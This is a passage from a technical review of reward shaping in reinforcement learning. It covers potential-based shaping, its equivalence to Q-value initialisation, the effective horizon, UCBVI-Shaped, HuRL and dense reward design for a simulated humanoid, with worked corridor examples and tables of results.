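Let the potential Φ be k/20 after k right doors and 0 once the episode ends. The task still gives a reward of 1 at the far end, with no discounting. Each right door before the last then gives a shaping reward of 0.05, and a wrong door subtracts all the shaping reward received so far. The last right door gives the task reward of 1 minus the 0.95 of shaping reward built up so far, so its net reward is also 0.05.

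| Episode | Reward before the last door | Reward for the last door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong door in room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong door in room 8 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Wrong door in room 20 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Reaches the far end | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

The reward is now dense, but each attempt's total is the same as under the original sparse reward. GRPO compares only these totals, so shaping has no effect on it. A coin-tossing agent trained with GRPO still needs about a million attempts to get its first success.

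REINFORCE adds up the rewards from each step onwards, so shaping changes its returns but doesn't help it either. If an agent in room 8 eventually fails, its return from there is −0.35 whether it fails at once or ten rooms later. Both doors in room 8 receive this same penalty, so it cancels on average. The potential therefore acts only as a baseline. It is a poor baseline for a beginner, whose true value in room 8 is almost zero, so it adds noise until the agent becomes competent.

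Q-learning does benefit from shaping, because it updates each estimate after a single step. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and the agent always takes the door with the higher estimate, choosing at random when they are equal. In room 8, the wrong door gives a reward of -0.35, so its estimate falls below zero and the agent tries the other door next time. The right door gives 0.05, so the agent keeps choosing it. Only room 1 takes longer to learn, because the wrong door there gives exactly 0 and the agent keeps choosing at random until it picks the right one. On average, the agent fails 10.5 times before it reaches the far end, compared with a million times without shaping.

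An agent that adds up only the next few rewards can gain for the same reason. It receives a total reward of 0.25 for choosing five right doors from room 1, before any wrong door cancels that reward.

For actor-critic methods, the gain from shaping depends on what the critic has learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic's estimate is already V(s) − Φ(s), shaping leaves every one-step error unchanged. For example, a coin-tossing agent can be expected to lose its 0.05 again soon after room 1, so a critic that has fully learned the agent's prospects gives room 2 a value of about −0.05. This drop in value cancels the shaping reward of 0.05, and the right door earns no credit. Shaping therefore guides such an agent only until the critic has learned these values.

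### What breaks if the final potential is not zero

If the final potential is not zero, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the return, and it depends on where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent can enter either of two final states from a starting state with a potential of zero. The first final state has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

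The corridor can go wrong in the same way. If the exit from room 1 has a final potential of 2 and every other final state has a potential of 0, leaving through that exit earns a reward of 2. This is rule 4 with c = 2, and the best policy under that rule is to walk straight out.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but an agent that failed in room 8 of the corridor would then keep its 0.35. The potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the last step cancels whatever shaping reward the agent has accumulated. Without discounting, any constant shared by all final states would also work, but with discounting, a nonzero constant would favour shorter or longer episodes, depending on its sign.

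Time limits need care because they can end an episode in any state. Grześ treats the state at the cut-off as final and sets its potential to zero for that episode only. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential there, because their agent treats the time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the discounted potential left over at the cut-off is at most 4% of the largest potential.

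The same condition applies when several agents learn together. Potential-based shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Grześ describes a two-player game that ends with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. If the final state with payoff −10 has a large enough potential, a new equilibrium appears in which both players head for that state.

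### Shaping as a choice of initial values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that tabular Q-learning can get the same effect without extra rewards, by changing the table's initial values. The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences with the same step size. The first receives shaping rewards, and its table starts at Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards, and its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

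The proof is by induction. Assume that the second table still equals the first plus Φ. When the agent moves from s to s′ with reward r, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This equals the second learner's error, so both tables change by the same amount and still differ by Φ after the update. The same argument applies to every later step.

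The two learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state. This is true of always taking the action with the highest estimate, of doing so except for a random action with probability ε, and of softmax, which favours actions with higher estimates. The proof extends to other temporal difference methods, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. An update to a network changes the estimates for many states at once. A designer also can't easily set a network's initial output state by state, so shaping is a practical way to supply the same information.

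Wiewiora used the equivalence to warn that, in a task where the agent has to reach a goal, initial values below the true optimal ones can make the search for the goal exponentially long. If the environment is deterministic, optimistic values, which are at least as high as the true ones, keep the search polynomial in the number of states and actions. An optimistic agent starts with high estimates for untried actions, so it tries them all, and each result that falls short permanently lowers one estimate. In a random environment, a single bad result is weaker evidence about an action's value.

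The starting level matters a great deal in the corridor. A potential of 1 in every room has the same effect as starting every estimate at 1, and it cuts the average number of failures from about a million to about 18. This constant potential contains no information about direction, but it helps because every wrong door immediately gives a reward of −1. The average is still higher than the 10.5 with k/20, because a right door now gives a reward of exactly 0, so the agent keeps choosing between the doors at random in each room until it has tried the wrong one there.

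A bad potential can do the reverse. If Φ = −k/20, a right door usually gives a reward of −0.05, while a wrong door in any room after the first gives back everything the agent has lost. An agent that has tried a wrong door will then prefer it to the untried right one. Reaching the far end is still the best policy, but the agent will usually take even longer to find it than one that chooses doors by coin toss. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which builds potentials from a language model's judgements, treats the theorem as a guarantee only about the end point of learning, because a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

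R-MAX, the algorithm that seeks out untried actions, is already optimistic, so the potential instead steers it towards the more promising unexplored states. When R-MAX plans, it treats every insufficiently explored state as a final state with an imaginary high value. The potentials of well-explored states cancel, so only those of insufficiently explored states affect its plans. Earlier work required these potentials to be at least as high as the true optimal values. Grześ traced that requirement to an algebraic mistake and proved that the agent stays optimistic as long as these potentials are not negative.

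### Potentials for actions, and potentials that change

Advice is often about actions, such as "brake before the bend", which a potential for states cannot express directly. A potential can also cover pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but the shaped action value is now Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them. If it simply takes the action with the highest shaped value, it may choose the wrong one.

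A potential may also change during training, for example as the designer or the agent learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy survives if the reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Each state then has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves, so the terms still cancel. The designer can't change a state's potential between those two moments. If the potential is 0.35 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when it leaves, the difference of 0.15 stays in the return.

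This is easy to get wrong in agents that store past steps and retrain on them. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. Recomputing only the potential on arrival breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both potentials with the latest function keeps the correct form, but the reward then changes slightly with every revision, and the theorem does not establish that learning will converge. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

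### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Designers would often like to write any reward they choose and have an algorithm make it safe. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2015. Their agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a), using the negative of the advice as its reward. Once Φ is accurate,

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. They claimed that if Φ started at zero, the agent could simply take the action with the highest shaped value and would still find the best policy.

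Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the claim is wrong. The agent must add back the current potential Φₜ(s, a), but the original proof used the initial potential, which is correct only for the first step. Once Φ has settled, the agent receives the task's reward plus the advice, so if it adds nothing back, it maximises that sum rather than the task's reward alone.

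Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method did not converge to the best policy, even with much more random exploration. The corrected method did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes the potential of recommended actions more and more negative, so adding the latest value back discourages those actions.

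Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the task's action values and the advice's values separately, and adds the two when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes, after which the agent uses only the task's values. This method found the best policy in the small grid despite the bad advice, and it learned faster with good advice in a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers set the number of episodes according to the quality of the advice, using 5 for bad advice and 50 for good in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance.

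### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Many exploration methods give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus depends on what the agent has seen before, so it doesn't fit the original rule for potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma reviews several recent ways to keep such bonuses from changing the best policy.

Two methods from 2024, by Forbes and colleagues, take the bonus back before the episode ends. Potential-based intrinsic motivation subtracts the sum of all the bonuses on the last step. Generalized reward matching can spread the subtraction over several steps. Without discounting, for example, it could offset a bonus of 1 by subtracting 0.25 on each of the next four steps. The best policy stays the same if the method subtracts every bonus in full within the episode and no subtraction depends on a bonus the agent has yet to receive.

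A 2025 method by the same group does not require bonuses to be cancelled out later. It compares the agent's estimates of task returns and future bonuses, and adjusts a bonus only where it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, this kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, while the methods that cancel bonuses out did no better than having no bonus. The guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged is weaker in practice, because the adjustments rely on the agent's own estimates, which are least reliable early in training.

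Lidayan and colleagues (2025) define a potential over everything the agent has experienced so far, including what it has learned about the environment. If this potential is bounded and only rises during training, its increases must eventually become too small to matter, so from some point on the agent's policy is within any chosen margin of the best one. The result covers many curiosity bonuses that the 1999 theorem excludes, but the agent can still make mistakes before that point.

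### The same best policy, but different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential affects learning, which the theorem leaves open. They trained PPO agents in a 9×9 grid crossed by a line of either wall or lava with a single opening. Stepping into lava ended the episode without reward. The map changed every episode, and the agent saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch around it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the shortest path around obstacles. Both ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per entry.

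| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

All three rewards have practically the same best policy, but the results differ widely. The unshaped agent mostly failed the lava task because it could not find the opening. The shortest-path potential guided it there, while the straight-line potential often directed it across the lava. In twenty further runs, agents received a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for increasing it. None of them learned either task, and they moved in loops.

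Setting the potential to zero in every final state keeps the best policy unchanged, but it also made agents more likely to enter the lava early in training. Every ordinary square has a negative potential, so stepping into the lava raises the potential. Halfway to the goal, that step earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, whereas the best step forward earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same amount over a whole episode either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an inexperienced agent encounters the 0.5 first. In the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

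Adding 1 to the potential of every ordinary square would turn this reward for dying into a penalty. In theory the shift doesn't change the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it can noticeably change how well shaping works with neural networks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried it only in the wall task with the smaller view, where three of the ten shortest-path runs had looped and never learned. They suspected that the cause was the small positive reward an agent gets for standing still when the potential is negative. The shift turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, whereas every unshaped run succeeded. One untested explanation is that the critic sees only a small patch of the map but has to learn V(s) − Φ(s), and Φ depends on the whole map.

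## When dense reward speeds learning, and by how much

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents learned at very different speeds from rewards that all had practically the same best policy. So we can't use a guarantee about the best policy to predict how much a dense reward will help. The most thoroughly tested way to predict this measures how much random play reveals about the right action.

### The effective horizon

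Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a deliberately simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. In room 1 of the corridor, GORP tries each door m times, choosing all later doors in each attempt by coin toss. It averages the returns for each door, fixes the door with the higher average and repeats the process in room 2. If trying single doors doesn't rank them correctly, GORP can instead try every sequence of k doors before it starts tossing coins.

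With A actions and T steps, the whole procedure takes T²Aᵏm steps. Writing m as a power of A turns this into

T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play is good enough to rank the actions. With A actions and T steps per episode, the number of attempts grows as Aᵀ in the worst case, so a task with H far below T is much easier than the worst case for its length.

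Under rule 1, which gives a reward only at the far end, a coin-tossing agent that has taken the right door in room 1 succeeds once in 524,288 attempts. GORP needs about 240,000 attempts per door, which makes H about 19. Under rule 2, which gives a reward for each right door, a wrong door always returns 0 and a right door at least 1. One attempt per door is therefore enough, so k = 1, m = 1 and H is 1. Rule 3 gives the same total reward as rule 2, but only when the episode ends. H is still 1, because a right door still leads to a higher total than a wrong one. In room 8, for example, the wrong door leads to a total of 7 and the right door to at least 8.

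If every door leads to the next room, later choices add noise to the return. GORP then needs about 18 attempts per door, and the effective horizon H is about 5, whether the reward for each right door comes immediately or at the end.

An alternative measure, the effective planning window, also counts the steps an agent has to search exhaustively, but it leaves out all reward after those steps. The two measures differ most when rewards are delayed.

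| Corridor | Reward | Effective horizon | Planning window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong door ends the episode | Far end only (rule 1) | About 19 | 20 |
| Wrong door ends the episode | Each right door at once (rule 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong door ends the episode | Total at the end (rule 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Every door leads on | Each right door at once | About 5 | 1 |
| Every door leads on | Total at the end | About 5 | 20 |

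The window is only 2 under rule 3 because a wrong door triggers the reward, so an agent that looks two doors ahead can see that one more right door adds 1. When every door, right or wrong, leads to another door, the agent has to look all the way to the end.

Delayed reward is no harder than dense reward as measured by the effective horizon, because GORP evaluates each action by the return of the whole episode. An algorithm that passes value back one step at a time would learn much more slowly from delayed reward, so the effective horizon is a better measure of difficulty for some algorithms than for others.

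Sparse reward does not always mean a long effective horizon. Suppose success is the only reward and random play reaches the goal with probability at least p after any action that leaves the goal within reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H ≤ 1 + log_A( ln(2T)/p )

One of their examples is a small empty room in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent has three actions and 100 steps. As in the corridor, the reward comes only at the goal, but here the agent can recover from a wrong turn. With p at about 1 in 730, the formula gives a bound of 8.5, and a more careful calculation lowers it to 1.6.

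GORP can also finish its attempts with a better policy than coin tossing. If that policy picks the right door 90% of the time, the effective horizon under rule 1 falls from about 19 to about 4. A good starting policy can therefore provide much of the benefit of a dense reward.

### How well it predicts real learning

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 environments in which actions have fixed effects: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games, and 33 MiniGrid worlds. They kept episodes between 10 and 200 steps long so that a program could list every reachable state, sometimes tens of millions of them. From these lists they calculated upper bounds on the effective horizon. They then trained PPO and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, for up to 5 million steps in each environment.

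In 104 of the environments, the action that looked best under random play was always optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these (77%), compared with 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The next test was how well the measures ranked the environments by the number of steps an algorithm needed. Among environments that PPO solved, the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the steps PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the planning window and 0.26 for the bound on R-MAX, the algorithm that seeks out untried actions. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74, 0.58 and 0.31. The steps PPO needed and the steps DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's steps about as well as the other algorithm's steps did.

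Estimates based on the effective horizon were typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. Those errors are large, but estimates based on the planning window were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps. The effective horizon there is at most 8.1, which gives a bound of about 18 million training steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

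The measure can greatly overestimate the training steps needed when a network applies the same skill in many places. In a 30-step version of Pong, it predicts about 5 billion steps. GORP needed more than 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that once the networks had learned to hit the ball, they reused the skill in later rounds, whereas GORP has to learn each time step separately.

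### What shaping changed

The same study made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid worlds, using three potentials: minus the distance to the goal (ignoring obstacles), the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent had picked up at least once. The shaping reward was the change in one of these potentials, or in the last two combined. The study then tested how well each measure predicted the effect of shaping on the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed.

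| Measure | Correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4-fold | 0.35 | 12-fold |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 2.1-fold | 0.70 | 12-fold |
| Measures that ignore reward | 0 | 1.3-fold | 0 | 1.9-fold |

The results are mixed for Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping. The effective horizon predicted PPO's response to shaping better than the planning window did, but predicted DQN's much worse. A likely reason is that PPO used returns that blend many steps, which resemble GORP's whole-episode returns, while DQN updated from one step at a time and so depended more on nearby rewards.

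The last row of the table shows the typical size of shaping's effect, because a measure that ignores reward always predicts no change, so its typical error equals the typical effect. In half of the comparisons, shaping raised or lowered the number of steps by a factor of at most 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. Predicting no change came closer to the true size of the effect than either of the other measures. However, the analysis includes only worlds that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it leaves out every case in which shaping determined whether the algorithm succeeded.

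These experiments also don't test exact potential-based shaping. The exact version leaves the differences between whole-episode returns unchanged, so GORP would choose the same actions with or without it, and the effective horizon would not change. The paper's appendix describes adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, but doesn't describe resetting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Without a reset, an agent that runs out of time three squares from the goal scores higher than one that runs out of time ten squares away, and these differences between failed episodes can shorten the effective horizon.

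The leftover potential can also change the best policy. Opening a door that the agent doesn't need adds 1 to the return, as much as reaching the goal. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, warn more generally that cutting episodes off at a finite horizon biases this kind of shaping. PPO and DQN also used a discount factor of 0.99 in these worlds, while the shaping reward had no discount. The results therefore apply to the informal progress rewards that designers often use, and provide little evidence about exact potential-based shaping.

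### Ruling out parts of the search

A dense signal can also help by showing an agent where not to look. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, study an agent that starts with a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value V*(s) of each state. They assume a known factor β of at least 1 such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state

The estimate may be too low, but multiplying it by β always gives an upper limit on the true value.

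Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, a method with strong guarantees for exploring small environments. UCBVI counts how often each action has led to each next state and uses the counts as a model of the environment. It gives an action tried n times a bonus proportional to 1/√n, which favors rarely tried actions. It then plans the best policy for the model with these bonuses, follows that policy for one episode and updates the counts.

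UCBVI scales its bonuses by the episode length T, because an agent that can earn at most 1 per step might earn T in total. The modified version, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the estimate Ṽ to scale them by βṼ instead, which may be much smaller. It also clips the planned value of each state at βṼ(s), which limits how good an unexplored state can look.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long passage, ten steps to the right of a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there. In a 30-step episode, the best policy earns 20. A first step to the right wastes two steps, one out and one back, so the agent can then earn at most 18. Suppose also that the agent's estimates of the reward it can still earn are exactly right, but it knows only that they are within a factor of β. At β = 1.1, its upper limit on the reward after a step to the right is 1.1 × 18 = 19.8. This is less than 20, so once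 the agent has tried the step often enough, it can rule out that step and everything to the right. At β = 1.5, the limit is 27, and the agent can't rule out going further from the estimates alone until it is eight steps to the right of where it started.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return an agent loses over K episodes by not following the best policy from the start. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their bound has the form

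regret ≤ T × βṼ_max × √(S_left × A × K) + C_Δ log K

Here Ṽ_max is the largest estimate and S_left is the number of states that the estimate cannot rule out. The second term accounts for ruling out the others. It grows with the number of actions that lead into the excluded region, and it becomes large if the estimate excludes them by only a small margin Δ. The bound on how often the agent may try such an action is proportional to (βṼ_max/Δ)². In the passage at β = 1.1, Δ is only 0.2 and this quantity is about 12,000.

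For ordinary UCBVI, the corresponding leading term is T² × √(S × A × K), where S counts every state. If the leading terms are a fair guide, the number of episodes needed for a given average loss changes by a factor of

(βṼ_max/T)² × (S_left/S)

In the passage with β = 1.1, βṼ_max is 22 and T is 30, so the first part is 0.54. If the estimate rules out half of the states, the agent needs about 27% as many episodes. At β = 1.5, βṼ_max is 30, the same as T, so the bonuses are no smaller than UCBVI's and the only gain comes from excluding states. These are comparisons between upper bounds, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

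The maze experiments fit this account. In a double corridor, the agent started in the middle with the goal on the left and many useless states on the right. UCBVI explored both sides, while UCBVI-Shaped mostly avoided the useless side and learned much faster. In a single corridor, with the agent at one end and the goal at the other, the gain was small because there were almost no useless states to rule out. The algorithm generally did best with both changes, followed by clipping alone and then smaller bonuses alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from excluding states.

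The quality of the estimate mattered less in an open grid, which has many routes to the goal. In the corridors, which have few routes, a large β slowed learning considerably. A designer who doesn't know β can run versions of the algorithm with several values and use a selection method that favours those with the highest returns. This worked about as well as knowing β, except when the true β was large.

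In the experiments, the estimates were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors. A designer would rarely have such estimates, and real errors are often systematic, such as those from measuring distance as if there were no walls. The algorithm was also given the reward function and had to learn only where its actions led.

The agent never receives the estimate as reward, although Gupta and colleagues call their method reward shaping. The bonuses fade, and clipping doesn't change the best policy as long as the condition holds. The agent can't gain reward by going in loops, as it can under a badly designed progress bonus. If βṼ is too low somewhere on the best route, however, clipping may rule out that route. The analysis gives a good reason why prior knowledge speeds learning, but it doesn't show that adding the same knowledge to the reward would have the same effect.

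### Shortening the horizon

In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) change the reward to address a weakness of potential-based shaping. Even with the ideal potential, when looking one step ahead would be enough, an ordinary learning algorithm still estimates returns over the full horizon, and those estimates are noisy.

Their method, HuRL, therefore lowers the discount rate as well. It takes a guess h(s) at the value of each state, called a heuristic, and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the agent with

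reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount rate: λγ

At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward plus the guessed value of the next state. For λ in between, the agent relies on experience for the near future and partly on the guess for the distant future. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. Setting λ = 0.95 with the same γ reduces that to about 17 steps.

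Exact shaping did not help REINFORCE in the corridor, because the shaping rewards cancelled over the rest of each episode. With λ = 0 and a heuristic of 0.5 inside the rooms and 0 outside, each right door before the last gives a reward of 0.495, a wrong door gives 0, and later rewards do not affect the update for that choice. REINFORCE can then learn which door to choose in room 1 without reaching the far end. The algorithm has to update its choices in every state it visits, because an agent that maximised only the short-term return from the start would learn nothing beyond the first door.

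The drawback is that a wrong heuristic can bias the policy. Suppose it gives the exit from room 1 a value of 2 and every other state 0. At λ = 0.9, leaving is worth 0.198 and reaching the far end is worth 0.112 because of the lower discount factor, so leaving is the best policy. At λ = 0.95, leaving is worth 0.099 and reaching the far end is worth 0.312, so reaching the far end is best. HuRL normally raises λ during training, which gradually removes the heuristic's influence.

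Cheng and colleagues prove that the agent's loss in the original task is the sum of two terms. One is the loss from solving the modified task imperfectly, which is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. The other is the bias from having changed the task. If the heuristic is within ε of the optimal values, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about 35ε, so a small error in the guess can have a large effect in the worst case.

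A useful heuristic can come from a poor policy. In one example, an agent moves along a row of ten squares, and a discount rate that is too low makes it go the wrong way. If the heuristic is the values of that short-sighted policy, the agent still goes the wrong way at λ = 0.5. A random policy earns even less from the starting square, but its values rise in the same direction as the optimal values, so using them as the heuristic at the same λ leads the agent the right way. The 104 environments in which random play ranked the actions correctly suggest that such cases are common.

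Cheng and colleagues recommend heuristics that are too low rather than too high, especially in states with little data. Gupta and colleagues instead require the heuristic to be an upper bound on the true value. They differ because their methods use the heuristic differently. In UCBVI-Shaped, an overestimate leads the agent to visit a state, and the visits then correct its plans. In HuRL, the agent receives reward every time it enters an overrated state, so the error persists until λ rises.

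The experiments used simulated robots and an actor-critic algorithm called SAC, with 30 runs per setting. In one task, a robot arm received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached a target. The heuristic was based on the distance to the target. SAC performed poorly both on its own and with potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster.

In four tasks whose rewards were already dense, Cheng and colleagues learned the heuristic from recorded attempts by earlier policies. HuRL again learned faster, but the gain was minor on one task, and on another HuRL may have settled on a worse solution. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues say this is because shaping changes the scale of rewards and values, to which SAC is sensitive, and does not shorten the horizon. Lowering the discount rate without a heuristic did no better than an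 agent that had first learned to imitate the recorded attempts, so the information in the heuristic was necessary for the further gain.

HuRL had a tuning advantage because the researchers adjusted the starting value of λ and its rate of increase for each task and heuristic. The best schedule for Hopper, a one-legged robot, kept λ close to 0.95 throughout. Performance fell when they held λ above 0.98. This supports the claim that the shorter horizon was responsible, but it also means the best results came without fully removing the bias.

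### When to expect a speed-up

A dense signal only has to rank actions correctly in the states the current policy visits, and adding a constant to a heuristic changes nothing in HuRL. This is why a random policy's values can be useful and why straight-line distance can fail. In the lava worlds, that distance was wrong at the barrier, where inexperienced agents needed guidance most.

Dense reward helps most when the agent would otherwise waste most of its effort. It removes a search of about a million attempts in the corridor, and it removes half of the maze from the search in the double corridor. An agent that already succeeds occasionally has much less to gain, which may explain why shaping typically changed the number of steps by less than a factor of two in the MiniGrid worlds that the algorithms could solve without it.

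This fits what Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed in 2025: with good coverage, rewarding each step has at most a polynomial advantage over giving only the total reward for each trajectory. An exponential saving must therefore have another source, usually reaching states the agent would otherwise hardly ever visit, and sometimes generalising to states it has not visited.

The learning algorithm must also be able to use the signal. Exact shaping helps Q-learning but not GRPO, and it guides an actor-critic method only until the critic has learned the shaped values. A designer whose algorithm gains nothing from exact shaping can lower the discount rate, use the estimate to direct exploration, or give up the guarantee and reward progress directly.

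## Hand-designed dense rewards in robot control and games

Rewarding progress directly is the usual choice in robotics. The designer lists measurable features of good behaviour, such as speed, posture and low energy use, and pays for all of them at every step:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one feature, and its weight w sets how much that feature counts. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), used such a sum to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at whatever speed the user commanded. These were its main terms:

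| Feature | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running speed | exp(−error²/0.5) | 10 |
| Turning speed | exp(−error²/0.5) | 5 |
| Upright torso | exp(−tilt²/σ) | 5 |
| Body height | exp(−(height − 0.6 m)²/σ) | 2 |
| Straight, symmetrical legs | Four terms of the same kind | 1 |
| Effort | Sum of squared motor torques | −0.0001 |
| Falling, or hitting itself | 1 if it happens, which ends the episode | −100 |

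Each exponential equals 1 when the robot matches the target exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A robot that misses the commanded speed by 0.5 metres per second still earns 61% of the speed reward, and one that misses it by 1 metre per second earns 14%. If the command is 3 metres per second, a robot standing still earns almost nothing, and walking slowly would barely increase its reward. A reward given at every step can therefore still provide almost no guidance early in training. Jeon and colleagues varied the commanded speed at random, so the robot also got slow commands that it could partly follow.

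### How one term takes over

The weights differ so much because the measurements have different units. If ten leg motors each exert 30 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 9,000 and the effort penalty is 0.9 per step. With a weight of −0.01, it would be 90. The positive terms add at most 26 per step, so two steps of running would lose more reward than the single penalty of 100 for falling, and the robot would do better to fall over at once.

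A sensible reward term can also outweigh the task if its weight is too large. Suppose the robot has to lean by 20° to run at the commanded speed, and σ is 0.5. With a weight of 5 on keeping the torso upright, running earns 10 for speed and 4 for posture, while standing still earns 5 in total. With a weight of 50, standing still earns more than running, 50 compared with 49.6.

Jeon and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters less with potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. With this shaping, the robot is rewarded only for changes in its posture score, so it is not penalized for holding a lean, however large the weight is.

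They trained the robot with PPO, ten times with each of three rewards: the speed terms and penalties alone, those plus three posture terms, and those plus the same posture terms as potentials. All three rewards led to similar scores on the speed terms and penalties. Runs with the potentials reached slightly higher scores slightly sooner, with about half the variance between runs. Without posture terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns.

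The two kinds of posture term differed more when each weight was varied from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Large weights on the ordinary terms spoiled the running, and the upright-torso term did the most damage because a running body naturally sways and banks. The potentials worked over a much wider range of weights. Even at the tuned weights, the ordinary terms held the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.6, while the robot trained with potentials ran at 0.639.

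The small gain in speed is not surprising, since the reward was already dense before shaping. The study left the discount factor out of the shaping reward because including it made learning unstable, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not strictly apply.

### Why distance to the goal can be a poor reward

A running robot's task is to follow the commanded speed at every step. When the task is to reach a goal, such as pushing a box to a target, distance to the target is only a proxy for success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that sparse rewards worked better than distance-based ones on tasks of this kind.

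Their method treats a failure as a success at a different goal. The policy receives the goal as an input, so one network can learn to push the box to any position. Suppose the target was on the left and the box ended up on the right. The agent stores the episode as it happened, then stores a second copy with the target changed to the right and the rewards recalculated. In the corridor, an agent that got only as far as room 8 would count as having succeeded at the goal of reaching room 8. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from records of other policies, as Q-learning can.

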